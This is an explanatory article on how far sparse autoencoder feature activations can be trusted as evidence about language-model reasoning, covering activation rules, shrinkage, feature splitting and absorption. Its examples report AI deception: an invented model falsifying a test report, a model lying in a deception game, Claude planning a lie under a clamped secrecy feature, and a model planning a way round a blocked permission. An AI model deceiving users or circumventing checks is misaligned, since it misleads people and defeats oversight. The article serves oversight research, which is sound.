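# Reliability of sparse autoencoder feature activations as evidence about model reasoning

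## What a feature activation is, and what people infer from it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each state as a short list of active "features", many of which people label with descriptions such as "deception" or "uncertainty". Researchers and AI developers then treat the list as a rough readout of what the model is processing. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining its parts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, and found millions of features, including some connected with lying, secrecy and power-seeking.

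People want this kind of evidence because the reasoning a model writes out can be incomplete, and readers sometimes can't tell from the transcript whether it is. In a test from *Telling FIBS* (2026), a model gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question ten times out of ten, then switched to a different answer after a hint. Someone who had only the transcript with the hint could not tell that the answer differed from the model's earlier one.

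### From text to activation vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes these lists through a stack of layers. OpenAI's GPT-3, an early large model, has 96 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each list as a running sum, which it calls the residual stream. Every layer reads from this sum and adds the result of its computation. The list the model holds for one token at one layer is an activation vector. It has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

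Part of each layer, called attention, moves information from one token's stream to another's. By the middle of the model, the vector at the word "agent" may therefore also encode that this agent is a spy, that he works for both sides, and that the user asked for a summary.

The individual numbers in the residual stream need not mean anything by themselves, because rotating the whole space, along with all the weights that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the numbers, and a vector can extend a long way along it, a little way, or not at all.

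### Concepts as directions, and more of them than there is room for

The linear representation hypothesis is the proposal that concepts correspond to directions. If it holds, an activation vector is roughly a sum of concept directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) also argues that directions are convenient for neural networks. Because the networks mostly compute weighted sums, a later layer can pick out a concept in one step if an earlier layer stored it as a direction. The hypothesis does not cover everything, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026)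 points to recent work on features with a more complicated geometry than a single line.

A vector with 1,000 numbers also has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model presumably deals with far more concepts than that. The residual stream has to carry the results of earlier layers, and halfway through a 50-layer transformer, those layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

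A network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. For example, three colours can be represented in a two-dimensional plane as arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart. If only red is present, at strength 1, measuring along the red arrow gives 1 and measuring along the green or blue arrow gives −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero then gives the correct strength for every colour. If red and green are both present at strength 1, each reads 0.5, half its true value. If all three are present equally, the arrows cancel to zero, so no decoder could distinguish "all three" from "none", as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

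A network can store more features than it has dimensions when few features are present at a time. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions and varied how often each feature occurred. When the features occurred often, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

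The number of directions that can be *almost* at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces can hold many more features with little overlap. Some overlap remains, however. For a million directions in 10,000 dimensions, a bound that Shi and colleagues review implies that at least one pair must overlap by about 0.01, on a scale where 1 means that two directions coincide. Overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. The effect of such a small overlap is slight, but these effects can add up when many features are active together.

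The 2022 paper calls it very unclear how far the toy results carry over to real language models, and some researchers now dispute that superposition correctly describes what happens in them.

### The decomposition

Nobody hands the researcher a list of a model's directions. A sparse autoencoder has to learn one from a large sample of activation vectors, under a training objective that rewards close reconstruction from few active features. The set of features it learns is its dictionary. Once trained, it approximates each activation vector x like this:

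x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

or, more briefly, x ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ. Here b is a fixed baseline, the same for every token. Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature. Each fᵢ is that feature's activation at this token, a number that is zero or positive, and for nearly all features it is zero.

Suppose an activation vector has just three numbers, x = (4.1, 5.2, 2.4), and the dictionary has two features. Let the baseline be (1, 0, 1). The first feature has direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and activation 5, and the second has direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) and activation 2. Then:

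(1, 0, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8)
= (1, 0, 1) + (3, 4, 0) + (0, 1.2, 1.6)
= (4, 5.2, 2.6)

The sum is close to x but not equal to it. The remainder, (0.1, 0, −0.2), is the reconstruction error, the part of the model's state that the active features don't capture.

The two directions in this example overlap by 0.48, so measuring along one also picks up part of the other feature. Subtracting the baseline from x and measuring the result along the first direction gives 6.02 instead of 5, and nearly all of the excess comes from the second feature. For this reason, an SAE can use different directions for measuring and rebuilding. Each feature has one direction that it detects and another that it writes, and the d in the formula is the one it writes.

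Real dictionaries are much larger. The largest of the three that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet has about 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activation vectors, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

### Direction, activation and label

When someone reports that "the deception feature fired", the phrase runs together three things that can go wrong independently.

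Training fixes a feature's *direction*, which is part of the dictionary and is the same for every text. The *activation* belongs to one token in one text, and might be 5 at one word and 0 at the next. The *label* is an interpretation written by a person or another language model after looking at passages where the feature was active, often the ones where it was most active. Templeton and colleagues liken automatic labels to helpful variable names. The comparison is apt because the model under study never uses the label, so a misleading label doesn't affect the model, just as a misleading variable name doesn't change how a program runs.

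Their Golden Gate Bridge feature shows why it matters to distinguish a feature's direction, activation and label, even when the label is a good one. At high activations, essentially every passage refers to the bridge. At low activations, the feature also responds to other San Francisco landmarks and to similar bridges elsewhere. The direction and label are the same for all these passages, but "Golden Gate Bridge" describes strong activations well and weak ones rather loosely.

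The label "deception" is harder to apply correctly than "bridge", because it is usually clear whether a passage mentions a bridge. "Deception" could describe lies, talk about lies, suspicion, secrecy, or the vocabulary of thrillers, and a handful of top examples may fit several of these equally well.

### Four claims that an activation may have to support

People cite activations in support of quite different conclusions. In rising order of strength:

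1. The text contains a cue, meaning a word or situation that goes with the concept.
2. The model represents the concept, so that its internal state carries information about deception and not only about particular words.
3. The representation affects what the model does.
4. The model is reasoning with the concept, for instance intending to deceive.

Shi and colleagues use a more technical scale with six levels. A level near the bottom requires that some decoder can extract a feature's value from the network's state. A higher level requires that intervening on the feature changes behaviour by the route the researcher proposed. The top level requires the researcher's account to predict what the network would do in situations that were not used to build the account. The scale does not include intention, which suggests that the last claim in the list goes well beyond what the field usually tries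 to show.

An invented example helps distinguish the four. A dictionary contains a feature labelled "deception". One user asks a model to summarise a spy novel, and the feature's activation reaches 8 as the model writes that the hero gave his handlers false papers. Another user pastes in a water pump's test log, which records three failures in twenty runs, and asks for a report to send to a buyer. The activation again reaches 8 as the model writes that the pump performed reliably in every test.

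The claim that the text contains a cue is true of the spy novel but not very interesting. For the pump, whether the claim is true depends on the user's request. If the user wrote "the buyer mustn't find out about the failures", the prompt itself contains a cue, and the feature might be responding to that instruction rather than to the false sentence that follows it.

Researchers have run into this confusion with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled activation vectors to detect one chosen concept. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes trained to distinguish honest instructions from deceptive ones, and finds that they do not consistently rank responses by whether the model actually lied. The paper also gives a formula for how often "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied" agree on trials where the two could diverge. If both instructions are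 equally common, the agreement is the average of the model's truth-telling rate under the honest instruction and its lying rate under the deceptive one. For example, if the model lies 10% of the time under the honest instruction and 60% under the deceptive one, the agreement is (0.9 + 0.6) / 2, or 75%. A detector that responded only to the instruction would then look like a fairly good lie detector. If the model always obeyed, these trials could not distinguish detecting the instruction from detecting lies.

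To support the claim that a feature represents a concept, the feature must respond to varied examples of it. If the same feature responds to a forged passport, to a swindler in a French novel and to an essay on the ethics of lying, it is tracking something more general than the word "false". Templeton and colleagues found many features that respond across languages, to images as well as text, and to abstract discussion as well as concrete examples. A feature can also be active without a cue in the wording. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, Anthropic describes features related to evasion and secrecy that were active while the model planned a way round a blocked permission, although the text it was writing mentioned neither.

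So if the label is right, it may be fair to say that the model represents deception in both halves of the invented case. But an activation is a single number, and it doesn't identify whose deception is represented. While the model writes the pump report, the number could relate to the model's own sentence, the user's motives, or a suspicion that someone had tampered with the log.

To show that a feature has **an effect on behaviour**, someone has to change the feature and watch the output. They might subtract its direction while the model runs and see whether the pump report changes. Measuring how strongly the feature activates is a poor substitute for this experiment. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence to complete with the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then switched features off to see which ones affected the answer, Sacramento. Only three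 of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. A feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, which did affect the answer, ranked 70th by activation, and one for California ranked 97th. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but one such case is enough to show that the most active features are not always the most influential.

A representation of deception can also shape the output without the model deceiving anyone. If researchers removed it from the model's state during the spy summary, for example, "false papers" might become "papers".

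**Reasoning with the concept.** The pump report is an intended deception only if the model had the information that some tests failed and wrote its sentence *because* it would give the buyer a false impression. The model might also have written the same sentence because it misread the log or slipped into stock sales phrases. An activation of 8 on the feature is compatible with all three explanations. Even if the model misread the log, the feature could be active because the model was representing the user's hopes of fooling the buyer.

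Better evidence would come from testing whether the model can state the number of failures correctly, and whether it stops writing the false sentence when the buyer already has the log. Even a well-labelled feature may not be enough evidence here. Anthropic thinks the features in the blocked-permission episode tracked that the model was circumventing a check, but did not indicate that it regarded doing so as wrong.

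### Reading about deception and deceiving

The spy summary is partly about deception, whereas in the pump report, on the worst interpretation, the model is deceiving its reader. One feature can respond to both, as we should expect given how the dictionaries were trained. Templeton and colleagues used general text, without the formatted human-assistant conversations that developers use to finish a model's training. The passages that most strongly activated their feature for biding time and hiding strength include film dialogue about waiting years for revenge. They expected to find such features because a model learns from many stories of betrayal and killer robots, and they caution that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

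Even when a model is asked about itself, its active features do not by themselves show what its goals are. "Scaling Monosemanticity" reports that when Claude 3 Sonnet was asked harmless questions, such as how it was feeling, the most active features included ones for ghosts, entrapment and an artificial intelligence that escapes human control. The paper does not take this as a sign of malicious goals. A model could use a feature for dangerous AI while explaining that its training makes it harmless.

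A feature that responds to dialogue about covert operations can also push the model towards concealment, though. When the same researchers held a feature for secrecy at five times its highest observed activation, Claude used its scratchpad, a space for working things out before it answers, to plan a lie to the user. This is evidence of a link between secrecy as a subject and secrecy in the model's own behaviour. It is weaker evidence about any particular transcript, because the researchers had never seen the feature reach that strength without intervention. The experiment doesn't show what the feature contributes at an ordinary strength, for example while the model is summarising a book.

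A model can also engage in a behavior without activating the feature expected for it. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had models play a game where lying about a secret role was the easiest way to win, and examined features from a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. Several features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" stayed mostly inactive during the lies, while one labelled "secrecy in interactions" activated reliably. The work is preliminary, and the researchers leave open whether the labels were wrong or the dictionary had no feature for this kind of lying.

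Anthropic faces this ambiguity when it searches training transcripts for strong activations of features linked to deception and similar concepts. It discards groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. In the invented case, this filter would discard the spy summary and keep the pump report. It would have to use the transcripts to tell them apart, since the activation is 8 in both.

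## How a sparse autoencoder decides which features are active

The activations 5 and 2 in the three-number example come from the encoder, the half of an SAE that turns an activation vector into feature activations. The other half, the decoder, is the weighted sum that rebuilds the vector. For each feature, the encoder holds a list of weights, which make up the direction the feature detects, and a single offset, the encoder bias. The computation has four steps:

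1. Subtract the baseline b from the activation vector x.
2. For every feature, multiply the result by the encoder weights number by number, add up the products and add the encoder bias. This gives the feature's pre-activation, p.
3. Apply the activation rule, which turns most pre-activations into zero. The numbers that come out are the feature activations, f.
4. Pass the activations to the decoder, which gives the rebuilt vector, x̂.

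In matrix notation, p = W_enc(x − b) + b_enc, then f = rule(p), then x̂ = W_dec f + b.

Suppose the first feature in the example has encoder weights (0.78, 0.67, −0.50) and an encoder bias of −0.2. Subtracting the baseline from x leaves (3.1, 5.2, 1.4), so the pre-activation is

0.78 × 3.1 + 0.67 × 5.2 − 0.50 × 1.4 − 0.2 ≈ 5

This feature's encoder weights, unlike the direction it writes, are almost exactly at right angles to the second feature's direction, so the second feature barely affects the reading. This works for two features in three dimensions, but when features outnumber dimensions, no choice of weights can cancel all the other features, so some interference remains.

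Because the third step discards nearly all of the pre-activations, what a reader sees depends heavily on the activation rule.

### The training objective

Training adjusts the weights and biases in small steps, over a large sample of activation vectors, to lower the average of this score:

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. In the example the error is (0.1, 0, −0.2), so this term is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The second term penalizes feature activity. S measures the amount of activity, and λ is a weight that the researchers choose. The two terms conflict because having more active features usually makes a closer reconstruction possible.

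The score doesn't depend on what a feature means. If an SAE fails to register deception on some token, its score worsens only by the reconstruction error this adds there. Training can also leave features permanently inactive, because a feature that never activates has no effect on the output and so gets little or no correction. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, call a feature dead if it hasn't activated for 10 million tokens. They note that only about 12 million of the 34 million features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary were alive. In their own SAEs, up to 90% of features died without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest SAE with countermeasures.

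The idea goes back to at least 1996, when the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparse coding to learn a dictionary for natural images. Sparse coding minimises much the same score as an SAE but has no encoder. Instead, an algorithm searches for the short list of features that scores best for each input, and adjusts the dictionary between searches. An SAE replaces the search with a single pass through the encoder, which takes far less computation when there are billions of tokens to process. A few researchers tried such methods on language models in 2021 and 2022. The approach became popular in 2023, when Cunningham and colleagues applied SAEs to a small open model and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied them to a one-layer transformer.

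### ReLU, the L1 penalty and shrinkage

The 2023 SAEs use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as their activation rule. It keeps every positive pre-activation and turns the rest into zero:

f = max(0, p)

A borderline pre-activation of 0.1 becomes an activation of 0.1. The L1 penalty is the sum of all the activations, so an activation of 6 adds twice as much to it as an activation of 3. Training with this penalty therefore tends to make every activation too small, an effect known as shrinkage.

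The size of the effect is easy to work out if the feature directions are orthonormal, meaning that they have length one and are at right angles to each other. Let h be the activation vector after subtracting the baseline, W the matrix of feature directions and z the list of activations. The score is then ‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, and it splits into a separate piece for each feature. If a is the feature's true coefficient (how far h extends along its direction), its piece is

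(a − z)² + λz

The slope of this expression is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero when z = a − λ/2. If a is smaller than λ/2, the best value that isn't negative is zero. So the score is lowest at

z = max(0, a − λ/2)

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with λ = 1, where a true coefficient of 1 comes out as 0.5 even though the SAE could have rebuilt the vector perfectly. At the same λ, 3 becomes 2.5 and 0.4 becomes 0. Every feature that stays active loses 0.5, which distorts comparisons between features. Two concepts with true coefficients of 3 and 1 differ by a factor of three, but their activations differ by a factor of five.

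The formula does not give exact amounts, because features in a real dictionary overlap and the encoder only approximates the minimum. The bias can still be measured. Gao and colleagues kept the same features active on each token in trained SAEs and looked for the activation values that would best reconstruct the vectors. These values tended to be higher than the original ones in ReLU SAEs, but not in SAEs with the TopK rule, which needs no L1 penalty.

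Rajamanoharan and colleagues removed the shrinkage from a ReLU SAE for a one-layer model by freezing its directions after training and learning a new scale and offset for each feature. This improved the reconstruction only a little compared with their own design, which suggests that training with an L1 penalty also produces worse directions. The results on Claude 3 Sonnet in "Scaling Monosemanticity" come from ReLU SAEs, so the activation strengths reported there are best read with shrinkage in mind.

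### Thresholds: gated SAEs and JumpReLU

Another weakness of ReLU is that changing the encoder bias affects both whether a feature is active and how strongly. Interference often leaves a small positive pre-activation on a feature whose concept is absent from the input. Lowering the bias by 0.5 would remove a spurious pre-activation of 0.3, but it would also reduce a genuine one from 3.0 to 2.5.

The gated SAE, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues introduced in April 2024, separates the two:

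f = max(0, p_mag) if p_gate > 0, and 0 otherwise

Here p_gate and p_mag are two pre-activations for the same feature. They use the same encoder direction, up to scale, but have different biases. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate. A borderline feature therefore gets either its full estimated strength or zero. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, gated SAEs typically needed about half as many active features as ReLU SAEs for comparable reconstruction.

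Since the two pre-activations share a direction, a gated encoder is equivalent to one with a single pre-activation and a cut-off. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, built this in directly. In their JumpReLU rule, from July 2024, each feature has its own threshold θ:

f = p if p > θ, and 0 otherwise

The penalty is now λ times the number of active features, so shrinking an activation from 6 to 3 does not reduce it. Google DeepMind (2024) said it adopted JumpReLU for Gemma Scope, its public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, because the original design struggled to detect features and estimate their strength at the same time.

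The threshold depends on the penalty λ for each active feature. In the orthonormal case, keeping a coefficient a removes a² from the squared error and adds λ to the loss, so it lowers the loss only if a is greater than √λ. With λ = 2.25, the threshold is 1.5, so a coefficient of 1.6 stays at 1.6 and a coefficient of 1.4 becomes 0.

For overlapping features, the paper derives a more general condition. Training pushes each threshold θ towards the point where keeping an activation right at the threshold reduces the error by λ on average over the training text. A tiny change in θ leaves the score of nearly every vector unchanged, so training estimates the effect from vectors whose pre-activation falls in a narrow window around θ. A pre-activation of 1.4 could be a real sign of deception in one passage and interference in another, but the same threshold applies to both.

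### TopK and competition between features

The TopK rule keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. It uses no threshold or sparsity penalty, so whether a borderline feature is active depends on how its pre-activation ranks against the others. Makhzani and Frey proposed the rule in 2013. Gao and colleagues brought it to large language models in June 2024 and used it to train an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4.

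Take a dictionary with three features, for test results, sales language and deception. While the model writes a sentence of the invented pump report, their pre-activations are 3.0, 2.5 and 1.2. In a short reply elsewhere ("Of course I read it"), they are 0.8, 0.3 and 1.2. The deception feature has the same pre-activation both times, but the rules treat it differently:

| Activation rule | Pump report (3.0, 2.5, 1.2) | Short reply (0.8, 0.3, 1.2) |
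|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0, 2.5, 1.2 | 0.8, 0.3, 1.2 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 2.5, 0 | 0.8, 0, 1.2 |
| JumpReLU, every threshold at 1.5 | 3.0, 2.5, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Under TopK, the deception feature is inactive in the report because two other features are stronger, and it is the most active feature in the reply. Under JumpReLU, which applies a fixed threshold, it is inactive in both, regardless of how strong the other features are. So if a TopK feature is active in one transcript and inactive in another, its own pre-activation may be the same in both, with only the other features' pre-activations differing. With a fixed threshold, the feature's own pre-activation must differ, although other concepts can still cause that difference if their directions overlap with the feature's.

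An SAE can leave out the feature an investigator is looking for and still reconstruct the vector with little error. If the three directions are orthonormal, omitting the 1.2 component adds 1.44 to the squared error, out of a total squared length of 16.69. The other two features still account for 91% of the squared length.

Keeping the same number of features on every token is also wasteful, because some tokens carry much more information than others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, December 2024) relaxes this rule. During training, BatchTopK pools the pre-activations of all n tokens in a batch and keeps the n × k largest, so the number of active features can vary by token. In the paper's SAEs, it ranged from one to more than 80. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes TopK as in effect setting a separate penalty on activity for each token, while BatchTopK sets one penalty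 for the whole batch.

During training, whether a feature is active now also depends on the other tokens in the batch. Suppose the pump report and the short reply form a batch of two, with k = 2. The four largest pre-activations are 3.0, 2.5, 1.2 and 1.2, so the deception feature stays active in both. If a token with pre-activations of 2.8, 2.2 and 1.9 replaces the reply, the four largest are 3.0, 2.8, 2.5 and 2.2, and the deception feature drops to zero in the report, although the report has not changed. Real batches are much larger (Bussmann and colleagues used 4,096), so a single other token has far less effect.

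After training, BatchTopK switches to one fixed threshold for all features, so that an activation in a transcript doesn't depend on the other texts in the same batch. The threshold is the average, over many batches, of the smallest activation kept in each. In the two batches above, the smallest activations kept were 1.2 and 2.2, which average 1.7. With that threshold, a pre-activation of 1.2 would become zero in either passage.

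### Which rules are in use

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes JumpReLU and BatchTopK as nearly equivalent and both state of the art, and the two performed about equally well in its tests. Recent work uses both. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), Google's open collection of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, uses JumpReLU throughout, with a learned threshold for each feature. For most of these SAEs, the training penalty grows as the number of active features moves away from a target. The targets range from 10 to 150, and some layers have SAEs at several of them. The same activations in the model can therefore look quite different depending on which SAE someone downloads.

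*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses JumpReLU, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK with the fixed threshold after training. ReLU with an L1 penalty is now used mainly as a baseline in comparisons such as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's, but much of the best-known evidence about features comes from autoencoders that use it.

### What a single pass can miss

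All these rules act on pre-activations that the encoder computes in one linear step, which limits their accuracy. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that if there are more features than dimensions and at least two can be active together, such an encoder must get the list of active features wrong on some inputs, even where a search would find the correct list. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap.

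The three colour arrows, 120 degrees apart in a plane, make the reason visible. If at most two colours are present at a time, every point in the plane has exactly one recipe, because it lies between two neighbouring arrows (or on one of them). A search that tries each pair will find it. Now consider a one-pass encoder that has to read red correctly at strength 1:

- Red alone must give a pre-activation of 1.
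- Adding green must leave the reading at 1, so the weights for red have to be at right angles to the green arrow.
- Adding blue must leave it at 1 too, so the weights have to be at right angles to the blue arrow as well.

No direction in the plane is at right angles to both arrows, so the weights would all have to be zero and the encoder bias would have to supply the 1. The encoder would then give red a value of 1 even when only green is present. A threshold can't fix this, because the pre-activation is the same whether or not red is present. TopK can't fix it either, because the same argument applies to green and blue, so all three would tie.

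How much this matters in practice is less clear. O'Neill and colleagues tested it on synthetic data with 16 known features in eight dimensions. When they supplied the true feature directions, searching for the best activations on each input clearly beat the encoder. But when the SAE learned its own directions, a search using those directions ended up performing about as well as the encoder.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with up to 10,000 features. A search with the true directions was nearly perfect at every scale tested. Replacing a trained SAE's encoder with a search hardly helped, because many of the directions in its dictionary were badly wrong. The paper concludes that the dictionary is the main problem.

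Their tests also withheld certain combinations of concepts from training, and the SAEs handled those combinations poorly. An encoder can learn shortcuts that work only for concepts that usually occur together. Concealment in a pump's test report might well be rare in the text an SAE learned from. Nobody has measured this failure directly in natural language, because no public natural-language benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts.

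A more sophisticated encoder can be worse at finding the true features. Matching pursuit selects features one at a time, subtracting each feature's contribution before it picks the next. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, which has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, this method reconstructed the vectors best but was poor at finding the true features. As they packed the features more tightly, its reconstructions improved but its features got worse, apparently because it was fitting the overlap between directions. This is a reason to be wary of treating low reconstruction error as evidence that the active features are correct.

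### What a zero means

An activation of zero means that the pre-activation fell below the threshold, not that the concept was absent from the model's state. With a threshold of 1.5, pre-activations of 1.49 and −3 both become 0, so someone who sees only the activations can't tell whether a feature was just below the threshold or far below it.

Researchers can examine the pre-activations, which are the values before the cutoff is applied. Gao and colleagues used them to check whether single features matched known concepts such as sentiment. Pre-activations show which features narrowly missed the cutoff, but they also include the interference that the cutoff is meant to remove. A pre-activation of 1.2 on the deception feature is at best a reason to look more closely.

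Even under favourable conditions, an SAE sometimes assigns zero activation to a feature whose concept is present. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, every concept is a direction and the researchers know exactly which concepts are present. The best SAE design had an F1 score of about 0.88, while linear probes averaged 0.97. F1 combines missed detections and false alarms, and equals 1 when there are neither. Allowing more features to be active reduced missed detections but increased false alarms.

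If the deception feature is zero throughout the pump report, the model may still have represented deception while writing it. The missing 1.2 would be part of the reconstruction error, or other features with overlapping directions would account for some of it. Either way, the word "deception" would not appear in the list of active features.

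## How a concept can be present while its feature stays silent

The mildest kind of false zero occurs when a concept falls just below a feature's threshold. A feature can also be zero when the concept it is labeled with is strong in the activation vector, because of the particular directions the SAE learned in training.

### One concept, several features

The smallest of the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet has a single feature for San Francisco. The 4-million-feature dictionary has two in its place, and the 34-million-feature dictionary has eleven, each for something more specific. Researchers call this feature splitting. Someone who treats one of the eleven as "the San Francisco feature" can see zero activation on many passages about the city, even though every feature is responding to the right text.

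Features for a word's first letter can also split. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined a dictionary for the earliest layer of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and found separate features for words that begin with a lowercase "l" and words that begin with a capital "L". To count such splits, they trained a linear probe on the best single feature, then another on the best two, and so on. The second "L" feature raised the F1 score by about 0.08, and each further feature added less than 0.01. They regard this kind of splitting as fairly harmless because the pieces are easy to find. That seems right for letters, whose variants are easy to list, but it is less clear for deception, because nobody knows in advance whether a dictionary will divide it by motive or by genre.

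A larger dictionary therefore contains some new concepts along with variants of features the smaller one already had. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some features carried new information and improved the smaller dictionary's performance, while others could only replace features that behaved similarly. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, report that when a dictionary doubled in size, only about a third of the larger one's features represented new concepts. Leask's team also trained a second SAE on the directions in a first one and found that many features were combinations of simpler parts. In an example cited by Chanin and colleagues, a feature for Einstein breaks down into "German", "physicist"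 and "starts with E". The Einstein feature can thus supply the "German" direction while no feature labelled "German" is active.

### Why training favours merged features

Suppose an activation vector is the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for red and one for triangle. If the autoencoder has a separate feature for each concept, both activate at strength 1 and the L1 penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A single "red triangle" feature pointing halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same vector exactly with one activation of √2 ≈ 1.41, the vector's length.

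Separate "red" and "triangle" features and a merged "red triangle" feature can both reconstruct red triangles perfectly, but the merged feature lowers the L1 penalty by 29% and halves the number of active features. With TopK, this leaves room for another feature to be active. The merged feature takes up a place in the dictionary, so merging is worthwhile for combinations that are common enough, and a larger dictionary has room for more of them. A separate "red" feature may then be zero on red triangles and active on everything else that is red.

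The problem is worse when one concept implies the other. Every occurrence of the word "short" starts with S, so a "short" feature can also add the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction. The general "starts with S" feature is still useful for other words, but it can be zero on "short". Chanin and colleagues named this absorption and proved that it lowers the training loss.

Their argument is easy to follow with two directions at right angles, g for the general concept and s for the specific one, both of length one. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

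- The general feature detects g − δs and writes g.
- The specific feature detects s and writes s + δg.

When both concepts are present, the vector is g + s. The general feature's activation is 1 − δ and the specific feature's is 1, so the decoder gives (1 − δ)g + s + δg = g + s, which is exact for every δ. When only the general concept is present, its feature has its full activation of 1. Absorption therefore adds no reconstruction error, but it lowers the L1 penalty when both concepts are present. With each activation weighted by the length of its decoder direction, that penalty is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 without absorption to 1.41 with complete absorption.

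The general feature still writes exactly g, so inspecting only that direction would not reveal the gap in what the feature detects.

### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues tested for absorption with spelling, where the correct answer is always known. They gave Gemma-2-2B examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activation vectors at the new words, then compared each probe with the SAE feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. They held out a fifth of the words for testing and studied Google's public SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features.

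No SAE detected first letters as well as the probes did. When a letter feature was active in a dictionary with a low L0, the word usually did begin with that letter, but the feature tended to miss many other words that began with it. Features in dictionaries with a high L0 tended to activate on most words that began with their letter, but also on many that didn't.

One feature in layer 3 looked like a good detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not activate on "short", although a probe for the same property classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. A different feature, for variants of the word "short", was active instead. Its direction overlapped with the probe's by 0.12, about a fifth as much as the main S feature's. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

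Overlap alone would not show that the model used this information, so the researchers switched off the "short" feature. The model's preference for the correct letter dropped sharply. When they first removed the part of the feature that lay along the probe's direction, switching off the rest had no significant effect, so the model was getting the letter S from the "short" feature.

They then counted how many of the words the probe classifies correctly also meet two conditions: all the main features for the word's letter are zero, and one other feature clearly has the largest effect on the answer. The absorption rate is the fraction that do. Absorption appeared in every SAE they tested, including some for two other small models, and was more common in larger dictionaries and at lower L0. Using the same approach, Bussmann and colleagues later measured a rate of 0.49 in a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B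 with an L0 of 40.

The count is probably too low, since it leaves out words where several features share the general direction or where the main feature is merely weak. Chanin and colleagues produced weak activations of this kind in synthetic data, by letting the general concept vary in strength:

| General concept, true strength | Specific concept, true strength | General feature's activation |
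|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 |

The general concept's feature can weaken even when the specific concept doesn't always imply the general one. When the general concept accompanied the specific one in 95% of cases, the general feature's activation still dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 whenever both were present.

This makes absorption plausible for concepts less clear-cut than spelling. If a dictionary has a narrow feature for exaggerated product claims, that feature may contribute part of the deception direction, and the general deception feature may be weak or zero in the invented pump report. The general feature would tend to miss familiar kinds of deception, which are common enough to have their own features. The absorption rate for first letters may not hold for deception. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic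 Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts and measures partial absorption.

### Hedging when the dictionary is too small

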